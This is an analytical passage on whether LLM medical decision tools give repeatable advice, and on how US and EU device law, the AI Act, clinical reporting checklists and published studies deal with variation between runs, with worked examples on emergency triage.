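There is some disagreement about whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. In September 2026, three months after the company's announcement, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may partly depend on how the term is defined. For its 2024 committee meeting, the FDA reserved it for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc uses fixed rules to set the dose, but patients can enter data and receive instructions through a conversation, so it could be classified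 either way.

MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them without generative AI. The FDA's experience is therefore mostly with software that does not write its own answers. A hospital considering an LLM tool should ask the manufacturer for repeated-run results, including the test cases, the product version and the number of runs, because neither FDA clearance nor a public summary guarantees that such results exist.

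## What EU device law and the AI Act require

Unlike US law, EU law explicitly requires repeatability of all medical device software. Section 17.1 of Annex I to *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), requires makers to design their software "to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The annex does not define repeatability or specify a test method, a number of runs or a limit on how much outputs may differ between runs.

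The MDR also covers LLM tools that the FDA does not regulate. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and the MDR has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose reasoning a professional can check. The triage tool for the man with the weak hand is therefore a device even if only nurses use it. A general chatbot that its maker does not intend for medical use is not a device, even if nurses ask it the same questions.

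### What a maker has to show

Because the duty is about design, a good test result is not sufficient by itself. The maker should be able to identify features that keep the output stable, such as a pinned version or a fixed rule that sets the urgency, and show evidence that they work. Under the MDR's annex on technical documentation, the maker lists the method it used to show conformity with each requirement and identifies the documents that hold the evidence, so simply stating that the product is repeatable would not be enough.

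The maker chooses the test method, though, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose the triage tool recommends emergency care on 97 runs in 100 and the family doctor on the other three. A maker that enters the case only twice could still report that it had tested repeatability, but it would have a 6% chance of seeing the two runs disagree. Entering the case 100 times would give it a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

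Section 17.1 also requires manufacturers to limit the harm from a "single fault condition", meaning the failure of one part or safeguard. This is little help with an LLM, which can draw an unlikely token and give a dangerous answer while working as designed.

### Diagnostic devices and laboratory tests

Section 15 of the same annex is more specific. It requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to provide "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose", based on appropriate scientific and technical methods. A tool that names a transient ischaemic attack as the likely cause of a man's weakness is arguably a diagnostic device. If so, its maker must show evidence of precision, which in metrology includes repeatability. But "sufficient", like "in line with their intended use", sets no numerical threshold, and the section requires the maker to state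 limits only for accuracy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), is worded more strictly. It covers tests on specimens such as blood and tissue. It contains the same sentence about software, but it also lists precision, "repeatability and reproducibility", as part of analytical performance. Manufacturers must demonstrate every applicable item on that list and justify any they leave out. Their technical file must describe their repeatability and reproducibility studies. For tests that patients carry out themselves, manufacturers must also report the performance laypeople obtain, which is a check on reproducibility across users.

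The IVDR doesn't set a number of runs either, but everyone involved knows roughly what a precision study should look like because laboratories already had an accepted design. Makers of LLM tools have no equivalent design to follow.

EU device law can treat similar products differently. A company might sell one tool that interprets blood results and another that interprets nurses' notes, both built on the same model with the same sampling settings. The blood tool would probably come under the IVDR and need repeatability studies in its technical file. The notes tool would come under the MDR, where its maker could try to argue from the design instead of providing such studies.

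### Identical outputs or stable enough outputs

On a strict reading of section 17.1, identical input must produce identical output. The wording gives this reading some support, because "ensure" is a strong verb and lawmakers listed repeatability beside reliability and performance, so it presumably adds something to them. *Analysis on AI in medical Device Legislation* (2021), from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health software companies, also treats repeatability as a separate requirement. The strict reading also matches what engineers expect of conventional software, which is the same output every time.

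However, section 17.1 also applies to physical devices that contain software, such as blood pressure monitors. No monitor gives exactly the same reading every time, so the strict interpretation would outlaw products that the MDR plainly allows. The IVDR, which the same lawmakers adopted on the same day, treats repeatability as a component of precision, which is a matter of degree.

The history of the sentence supports the same reading. It comes almost unchanged from the 1993 directive that the MDR replaced, which required the repeatability, reliability and performance "of these systems according to the intended use". The intended use clearly qualifies all three properties in that wording. Nothing suggests that lawmakers meant to change the rule, although one could argue that the intended use qualifies only performance in the MDR's wording.

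The better reading is therefore that outputs must be stable enough for the intended use. This reading also gives more sensible results, as the example of the man with the weak hand shows.

| What the tool does on repeated runs | Identical outputs required | Outputs stable enough for the use |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends emergency care every time, in different words | Fails | Passes |
| Recommends the family doctor every time, in the same words | Passes | Passes on repeatability, fails on performance |
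| Recommends emergency care on 97 runs in 100 and the family doctor on three | Fails | Fails, unless the maker can justify that rate for a possible stroke |
| Returns a stored copy of its first answer | Passes | Unknown until someone tests fresh runs |

The looser reading, which allows some variation, requires more testing than the strict one. Under the strict reading, a maker could fix the seed, make the arithmetic batch-invariant and argue that variation is impossible. A maker that accepts some variation has to know how much there is and which patients it affects, and this is hard to learn without repeated runs.

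The weakness of this reading is that the maker describes the intended use, so a company could write that its tool merely "offers suggestions for consideration" and claim that almost any variation is acceptable. The MDR limits this tactic, because the intended purpose includes what the company says in its promotional material. Annex I also requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. Still, two honest companies could set very different limits for the same kind of tool, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

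### From the legal text to the notified body

A device's class determines how closely the manufacturer's evidence is checked. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed stroke can do either, so there is a strong case for putting the triage tool in class III.

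Makers of most class I devices certify their own products. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) has to review the maker's quality system and technical files. It examines the file of every class III device, but only a sample of a company's devices in class IIa and most of class IIb. If a company's only device is an LLM product, the sample will include it.

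A notified body can ask for further tests or evidence, so one that understood LLMs could refuse a certificate until it saw results from repeated runs. It isn't required to ask for them, and another notified body might accept a description of the temperature setting.

Guidance could narrow that gap, but the most relevant document is older than the problem. MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR)/Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which representatives of all the member states sit. It divides the evidence for medical software into three parts:

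- a valid clinical association, meaning that the output is related to the patient's condition
- technical performance, meaning that the software generates the intended output from the input accurately, reliably and precisely
- clinical performance, meaning that the output is relevant to the care of real patients.

Repeated runs belong under technical performance, and a manufacturer could cite the word "precisely" to justify them. But MDCG does not describe repeated runs of an LLM or explain how to judge precision when the output is a paragraph. A manufacturer could enter each test case once, compare the answers with a reference and present the result as evidence of technical performance. Like the FDA's draft, the guidance is not legally binding.

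### The Prof. Valmed certificate

In August 2024, TU Dresden (2024) listed variable results among the concerns about medical LLMs and noted that approving them was a challenge for authorities in the EU and the US. By April 2025, a notified body had certified one, Prof. Valmed. VDE (2025), a German technology organisation that helped the company behind it, announced that month that it was the first AI-supported decision support tool to obtain a class IIb certificate. *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that interviewed the founders, describes it as the first LLM to be cleared as a medical device anywhere.

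Doctors use the product to get recommendations on diagnosis and treatment. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, the model searches a database of validated medical sources and answers with references. The company's chief executive calls the recommendations "transparent, verifiable, and supported by source references" in T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment*.

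A doctor can use references to check the answer on the screen, but they don't show whether the system would cite the same sources or reach the same conclusion on the next run. Supplying documents doesn't reliably make answers more consistent either, as the mixed results for NotebookLM and the HIV drug questions showed.

VDE (2024) reported that an outside body, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, was validating the product as part of the approval process. VDE founded the hub with the German state of Hesse. The validation may have included repeated runs, but no repeated-run results appear to be public. EU law does not require the company to publish them, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. By contrast, the FDA published a summary of UpDoc.

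A notified body certified a product built on an LLM, so it evidently did not consider such models incompatible with the repeatability rule in section 17.1. It is harder to know whether it accepted some variation in output, since the company may have configured the product to give the same output every time.

Philipps University Marburg's registered trial, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, will test whether doctors with access to Prof. Valmed identify rheumatic diseases better than doctors with conventional decision support. This would measure the product's average benefit. Doctors could do better with it on average even if it gave them different advice about the same patient the next day.

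### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI-based medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's review, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes this as settled after a political agreement in May 2026. Because so little software falls in class I, most LLM decision support that counts as a device will have to meet both laws.

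Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The words "in those respects" require a steady level of accuracy, which a system can maintain even if its individual answers keep changing. A tool that is right on 80% of cases every month meets this consistency requirement on its face, even if it fails different patients each time.

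Another part of Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings. A regulator could treat contradictory advice on identical notes as such an inconsistency. However, this part is mostly about coping with disturbances, and its examples are backup and fail-safe plans. Makers must declare levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare how often the advice changes when the notes are identical.

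Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring repeatability. Testing must ensure that high-risk systems perform "consistently for their intended purpose", and the maker must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. Such thresholds suit a model that picks its words by random sampling. A maker might commit, for example, to a tool that sends patients with warning signs of stroke to the family doctor in no more than one run in 1,000. But it could check this by running each of several thousand cases only once. The average error rate could then meet the threshold even if the tool gave the wrong advice on a third of runs for a few kinds of patient.

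The Act may be more useful for dealing with suppliers. Under Article 25, the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act to add fines for breaking this duty and keeps suppliers of free, open-source general-purpose models subject to it. A device maker could use such an agreement to obtain notice of model updates and details of seeds and batching.

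MDCG (2025) and the EU's AI Board issued joint questions and answers, MDCG 2025-6, on combining the two laws. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and technical file, and that the Act does not change a device's class. The joint guidance sets no protocol for testing an LLM over repeated runs.

Authorities presume that a maker meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others,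 including those on accuracy and robustness, where a method for repeated runs would most naturally go.

### When the AI Act's rules start

The missing standards are one reason why the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply to any medical device.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus came into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product laws such as the MDR |
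| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that may limit some AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in medical devices |

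The triage tool may belong in two rows, because it is a medical device (August 2028) and emergency triage is also on the separate list (December 2027). The Omnibus requires such a product to follow the device assessment procedure but does not make clear which date applies.

The AI Act will cover products already on sale when its rules start only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing one LLM with another seems to be a significant change. It is less clear whether the same is true of an update that the LLM's supplier makes without telling the device maker.

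The acts due by 2 August 2027 could matter most. In them, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 for certain devices if the MDR protects patients at least as well. To decide that for Article 15, it would have to judge how much protection section 17.1 gives, and therefore what "repeatability" means. If it concluded that the MDR was enough without saying what evidence section 17.1 requires, manufacturers would have one vague rule to follow instead of two.

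The Omnibus creates a separate code for generative AI, AIH 0301, which an organisation must use when it applies for designation as a notified body to assess such systems. This should make it easier to see which notified bodies have the right expertise, although the code does not specify what they should test.

### The proposed revision of device law

A second reform could take medical devices out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would amend the MDR and the IVDR and move both from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. High-risk duties such as those in Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the law for each sector.

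The medical device industry had hoped to get an exemption through the Omnibus. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI got one and medical devices did not. The final text moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028. A similar arrangement for medical devices would let the Commission spell out what section 17.1 means for an LLM. If medical devices moved to Section B without matching requirements, section 17.1 would again be the main rule on repeatability.

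The European Parliament's public health committee has approved the proposal, largely keeping the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing organisations, warned in September against removing devices from the AI Act alongside the reform. Its members sell testing and certification, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, as device makers do. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, must also agree before the law changes.

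Two other parts of the proposal would affect how often anyone checks a tool's repeatability. Certificates now last at most five years but could become valid indefinitely, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. The timing of those reviews matters more than the expiry date for an LLM tool, because its supplier may replace the model several times in five years.

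The Commission would also rewrite Rule 11, which currently leaves virtually no software in class I, according to Gleiss Lutz. Lawyers disagree about how much would change, and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. Any decision support tool that dropped to class I would usually lose its notified body review and the high-risk status that depends on it. Section 17.1 would still apply, but only the maker would check its evidence before the product went on sale.

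## What clinical validation studies check

Neither US nor EU law prescribes a repeatability test for LLM tools, so a hospital might look for evidence of repeatability in published studies, but most contain none. Reporting checklists for medical LLM studies cover repeated runs to varying degrees, but a team that enters each question only once can still comply with all of them.

### What the reporting checklists require

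A reporting guideline lists what a paper should contain but does not set requirements for the experiment, so authors can often satisfy an item by stating that they did not perform the step it covers.

MI-CLEAR-LLM is the most demanding reporting guideline on repeatability. Park, Suh and colleagues published the original version in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (2024), and the Korean Journal of Radiology announced that it would ask authors, reviewers or both to use it. Authors should state how many times they entered each query, how they combined the answers and why, and settings such as temperature. If they repeated their queries, they should also analyse how reliable the answers were. Park and colleagues warn that without these details, readers cannot rule out that a team ran its questions several times and published the most favourable result.

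If a tool has an 80% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. The best of five runs would average about 87%, roughly 7 points above the tool's expected score.

The score also depends on how a study combines repeated answers. A tool that scores 80% on single runs would score 90% if the majority of three answers counted, and 99% if one correct answer in three were enough. MI-CLEAR-LLM allows all three methods if the authors explain their choice, but a nurse who asks the tool once would get the single-run accuracy of 80%.

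*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extended the checklist to models that researchers host themselves or reach through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model. The update calls for an analysis of consistency across attempts "where applicable", so a single attempt is still acceptable. Its examples of good reporting include two studies that used temperature 0 or greedy decoding to remove randomness. The batching experiments showed that these settings may not remove all randomness on a shared server.

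TRIPOD-LLM covers a wider range of research, including studies that develop new models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items, and two of the subitems mention consistency. Item 6c covers how the model generated its text, including settings such as the seed and temperature, and the consistency of outputs during prompt design. Item 7a covers measures of output quality, such as consistency. Neither subitem specifies repeated runs.

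Item 6c does not apply to studies that evaluate LLMs within a clinical workflow, and item 7a does not apply to classification tasks, which would presumably include choosing a triage level. A hospital that studied a triage tool in its emergency department might therefore not have to report on either. Other items help with version changes, because researchers must give the date on which they ran a closed model and, where applicable, the results of any update.

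CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. In its development, 531 people voted on the candidate items before an expert panel settled the list (Huo, Collins and colleagues, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). Authors have to describe "any evaluation of reproducibility", but only "if undertaken", according to the CHART Collaborative's companion article, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025). The companion article's sample text for an invented study reads, "We did not assess the reproducibility of responses", though the article cautions that its samples show how to fill in the checklist and are not models of good method. CHART's flow diagram also has a box for the number of repeat queries and discrepancies, so readers can easily see when a study ran no repeats.

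The CHART Collaborative observes in its companion article that existing AI guidelines generally concern deterministic algorithms with predefined outputs. A checklist for such algorithms does not need to include repeated runs. The older AI checklists include CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and STARD-AI. CONSORT-AI, introduced in 2020, adds 11 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical evaluation of decision support, and STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy.

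| Checklist | Requires repeated runs? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | No | Yes: the number of attempts, and a reliability analysis if there were several |
| TRIPOD-LLM | No | Partly: settings and consistency, for some types of study |
| CHART | No | Yes: any reproducibility analysis the authors carried out |
| CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI, STARD-AI | No | No, since they generally assume deterministic software |

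### How many studies repeat their queries

Suh, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient Transparency in Stochasticity Reporting in Large Language Model Studies*, reviewed 159 studies from the top tenth of clinical journals, published between November 2022 and June 2024. In 134 of them (84%), researchers did not report how many times they asked each question. Only 20 studies (13%) included an analysis of reliability across repeated attempts.

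Some of the 134 teams may have repeated their queries without mentioning it, and selective reporting would be hardest to detect in those cases. Of the 23 studies that disclosed repeated attempts and explained how they used them, 17 based their main results on one attempt, such as the first. Three averaged the results, two counted a question as correct if any attempt was right, and one took a majority vote.

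Radiology has a similar record. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 56 (23%) reported the number of attempts, and 51 of those had repeated their queries. Among the 51, 28 (11% of all 246 studies) analysed the reliability of the answers. Only 68 studies (28%) gave the exact model version, and 88 (36%) gave the date of use. By the review's main count, 41 (17%) reported settings such as temperature.

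A hospital cannot tell whether a reliability figure applies to the model it would be buying unless the figure comes with a version or date. In the conference poster *Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*, Hanauer, Chen and Zheng report that clinical research papers often omit these details. Of 173 papers they found in February 2024, 42% gave neither the model's version nor the date of use. Only 13 of the 96 papers that used GPT-4 reported its settings.

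The checklists had not visibly improved reporting by the end of 2024. In the radiology review, 27% of studies stated the number of attempts before TRIPOD-LLM first appeared in July 2024, and 18% did afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is a weak test of whether checklists work, because the later period lasted only five months and many researchers had probably finished their experiments before they could have read the checklist.

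Small reviews of more recent work have found gaps in reporting. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that authors seldom reported measures to support reproducibility. Of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026), two reported model parameters, none gave its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for LLMs.

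### What one answer per question leaves out

A study can follow a checklist closely and still provide no evidence of repeatability. Miao, Gu and colleagues wrote 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common imbalance of vaginal bacteria, for *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026). In July 2026 they entered each question once into ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao, in a new conversation each time, and kept the first complete answer. Five senior gynaecologists graded all 305 answers.

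The gynaecologists classed 31 answers (10.2%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe. ChatGPT had the fewest, with four out of 61 (6.6%), and Doubao had the most, with nine (14.8%). The differences between the chatbots could be due to chance. Miao and colleagues completed the CHART checklist and state that they did not assess repeatability and that their results reflect a single point in time.

The gynaecologists' safety ratings had an inter-rater kappa of 0.881, which shows that they agreed about the answers they graded. It does not measure whether the chatbots would have given the same answers again.

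The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 15.7% for ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers. It uses the Wilson method, which needs only the observed proportion $\hat{p}$ and the number of answers $n$:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96. The formula has no term for how much the answers to one question vary, because a single answer per question cannot reveal it.

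Suppose one chatbot always gives unsafe answers to the same four of 61 questions and safe answers to the rest, while another has a 6.6% chance of giving an unsafe answer each time it is asked any question. Both could give four unsafe answers in a single round, and they would then have the same 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe answers, 2.6% to 15.7%. After ten rounds, the first would still have given unsafe answers to only four questions, but the second would have given at least one unsafe answer to about 30 of the 61.

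The interval may be wide enough for an estimate of the average rate. If the questions were a random sample of what patients ask, it would account for both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. It does not separate these two sources of variation. Miao and colleagues also chose the questions partly for their clinical importance, so the sample was not random.

Some factors affect all of a chatbot's answers at once, and an interval based on counts cannot account for them. The researchers queried the chatbots on different dates in a fixed order, so a temporary change to one service would look like a difference in quality between chatbots. They also did not record whether they used free or paid accounts, or whether a service had switched them to a fallback model.

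Studies like this may use single runs partly because experts have to grade the answers. With three runs per question, each gynaecologist would have had to grade 915 answers instead of 305. But researchers could measure repeatability without having experts grade every answer in full, by extracting the recommended action from each extra run and sending the experts only the conflicting answers.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

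Repeated runs can also give precise results for a different system from the one patients use. The 2025 update to MI-CLEAR-LLM describes the API as more appropriate than a web chatbot for standalone medical questions, because each API query is independent of earlier ones. This makes the experiment cleaner, but patients mostly use the chatbot, which adds hidden instructions and features.

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Duke University tested GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on 50 questions that patients had posted on an online medical consultation service. In April 2026, they submitted each question to each model three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the API, which gave 600 answers. They used fresh sessions with no memory or personal data, left the API's system instructions blank and otherwise matched its settings to the website as closely as they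 could. Only GPT-5.4 could search the web.

In August they added ChatGPT Health, a version of the website for personal health questions, which ran on GPT-5.3. It activated for only 42 of the 50 questions because the other eight were about someone else's health. It produced another 126 answers.

The team compared answers using Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure that Yeh and colleagues used for lists of missing kidney drugs. They compared the cited webpages, the websites hosting them, clinical concepts the patient had not mentioned (such as diagnoses, tests and treatments), and levels of care from self-care to calling 911.

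| Items compared | Model | Two runs, same access mode | ChatGPT against the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages cited | GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Websites cited | GPT-5.4 | 38.9% | 29.8% |
| Clinical concepts | GPT-5.3 | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Clinical concepts | GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Levels of care named | GPT-5.3 | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| Levels of care named | GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 71.4% |

If two lists of the same length have Jaccard similarity $J$, each shares $2J/(1+J)$ of its items with the other. Two runs in the same access mode therefore shared nearly 80% of their clinical concepts but roughly 30% of their webpages, or about one of the four or five that each answer cited. Anyone who asks again will probably get mostly different references.

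The clinical content was more stable, but about one in five of the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals in one answer was missing from the next. The team used GPT-5.4 to extract these concepts, and any inconsistency in its extraction would make the answers look less alike than they were.

The figures for levels of care can overstate how well answers agree, because they measure only which levels each answer named, and most answers named several. One answer might advise calling 911 for any weakness and seeing a doctor about tingling, while another might reserve 911 for a collapse and suggest seeing a doctor about weakness. Both name the same two levels, but the man with the weak hand would call 911 under the first and see a doctor under the second. GPT-5.4's answers named about four of the five levels on average. Two answers that each picked four levels at random would have an average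 similarity of 68%, not far below the 74% in the table.

Most of the disagreement between ChatGPT and the API also appeared between runs of the same system. For webpages, similarity between runs was 17.5% within one access mode, and switching between ChatGPT and the API lowered it by only another 6.6 percentage points. Without repeated runs, Pu and colleagues could have mistaken nearly all of this variation for an effect of the access mode. The additional drop from switching modes was statistically significant for webpages, websites and clinical concepts, but not for levels of care.

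The clinical concepts in ChatGPT Health's answers closely resembled those in ordinary ChatGPT's, with a similarity of 64.5% between the two and 65.4% within each. They differed more from those in the API's answers, with a similarity of 61.4% between the two and 66.2% within each. The team collected the Health answers about four months after the others, so an unannounced model change could have contributed to the differences, although OpenAI's release notes list no update to GPT-5.3 in that period.

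The access mode had a greater effect on how the answers addressed the patient. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words and the API's averaged 268. ChatGPT asked for more information in 76% of answers, ChatGPT Health in 91% and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, the API asked more often than ChatGPT, in 77% of answers compared with 52%. A researcher therefore could not measure the gap once and apply the same correction to later models.

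These differences can affect safety, because a question such as "Has your face drooped?" may lead a patient to mention a warning sign. However, the study did not grade the answers for accuracy or harm, so it cannot show which access mode is safer. Both models also have successors.

Pu and colleagues argue that regulators should require developers to provide APIs that reproduce what consumers see. Currently, researchers testing the consumer product at scale have to copy answers from a web page by hand, and the API may behave differently from that product. Either method is useful if researchers report which system they tested, but only a quarter of studies in the radiology review mentioned using an API.

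### Testing in the hospital

When a hospital buys a tool, its installed version may combine the model with local instructions, documents and patient records. Published results for the model alone, or for another hospital's version, may not apply to it.

*Bridging the gap* (2025), a step-by-step guide to introducing LLMs in health care, recommends continuous and systematic evaluation because the models are probabilistic. It proposes checking five points, abbreviated ACUTE: accuracy, consistency, semantically unaltered, traceable and ethical. Hospitals do not have to follow this advice, and it is not evidence that they routinely rerun cases before purchase or after an update.

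Hospital laboratories routinely check the manufacturer's precision claim for a new analyser with a short experiment like the one Chesher describes. A hospital that buys an LLM tool may have no such claim to check. Neither UpDoc nor Prof. Valmed appears to have public repeated-run results, so a hospital buying either would have to request figures or produce its own.

A hospital would need a test copy of the tool as installed, with the same instructions and documents, and permission to run it many times to produce its own repeatability data. It should keep every answer with its date and the tool's version so that it can compare individual answers after an update. A small test leaves considerable doubt. If staff enter 60 representative cases twice each and see no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could still be almost 5%.

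## How a repeatability requirement could be written

A rule could require manufacturers to test a tool's repeatability on behalf of every hospital that buys it, so that each hospital has figures to start from. The rule could also limit how often the tool's advice changes between runs. Meeting that limit would not show that the advice is right, because a tool can give the same dangerous answer every time.

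### Errors that repeat

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small, now outdated OpenAI model, on symptoms written in Japanese. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Six scenarios described emergencies, such as a sudden severe headache or a swollen face with throat discomfort, and Harada combined them with invented patients to make 24 urgent cases.

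With the first of two prompts, the most common action for each case accounted for an average of 44% of its runs at temperature 1 and 91% at temperature 0. Every output at both temperatures recommended too little urgency, and at temperature 0 the model usually advised self-care for the sudden headache. Harada writes that lowering the temperature made the model "more stably wrong". The second prompt gave almost the same results.

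The prompts may have caused much of the error, because they assigned the model the role of a layperson rather than a clinician, and it may have predicted what an untrained person would do. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to real triage tools. But under a rule based only on agreement, the second configuration would have scored far above the first, although both were equally unsafe.

More capable models also repeat errors. Gürses and Ceylan (2026) asked 11 models the same 100 Turkish anatomy questions three times, at least 12 hours apart. ChatGPT-4o chose the same option every time for 94 questions and was wrong on nine of those, while ChatGPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no repeated errors. On 23 questions, at least one model gave the same wrong answer in all three runs. Two or more models did so on 12 of the 23, so asking a second model would not always give the right answer.

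A repeatability limit therefore needs an accuracy limit beside it. For higher-stakes uses of educational tools, Gürses and Ceylan suggest that a model should be consistently right on at least 90% of questions and consistently wrong on no more than 1%. Three of their 11 models met both criteria. However, 100 questions are too few to confirm that a model meets the 1% limit, since a model with no repeated errors on them could still have a true repeated-error rate of 3%.

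### Objections to a requirement

Clinicians vary too, and some evidence suggests that they vary more than the models. *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source* compared treatment plans for 40 invented patients with a dislocated shoulder. Three residents and three specialists all chose the same plan for 15% of the patients, whereas ChatGPT gave consistent answers for 70% when two people entered each case. But agreement among six doctors is harder to reach than agreement between two answers. The 15% also measures agreement between different doctors, not whether one doctor would choose the same plan twice.

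Test-retest figures are rarer. *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* cites test-retest kappas of 0.33 for nurses and 0.18 for nursing students, and suggests that badly written scenarios may explain the low values. Agreement between different nurses can be much higher. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses sorted 30 written cases into urgency levels and reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

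The figures for human repeatability vary too widely to assume that a tool is more consistent than the staff who use it. The objection is a good reason to have nurses judge some of the test cases twice, and perhaps to set the limit at their level of variation, but a weak reason to leave the tool untested. A manufacturer can also reduce a tool's variation in every hospital at once with a software change, which is not possible with nurses.

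A second objection is that many cases have more than one acceptable answer. Landon and colleagues chose their hospital cases for this reason. If two answers are equally good for the patient, the test can count them as equivalent. This works less well when the answers are opposites, such as restarting a blood thinner or waiting, because each carries a different risk and which one the patient faces would depend on chance. A better tool would report on every run that the decision is close and describe the risks of both options. That answer is both repeatable and more accurate than either recommendation alone.

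Critics can also point out that no one can test every way patients may describe their symptoms. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical image questions in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*. Laboratories can't test every blood sample either, so they test a selection. A sample of cases can likewise estimate how often the advice changes, provided that the cases resemble those the tool will be used on.

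The choice of test cases can change the result considerably. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, LLMs gave the right triage advice for 67.6% of cases designed to represent real users' problems, compared with 57.8% of traditional test cases. Those figures measure accuracy, but the choice of cases could also distort a disagreement rate. Manufacturers should therefore have to describe where their cases came from.

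### Variation as a warning sign

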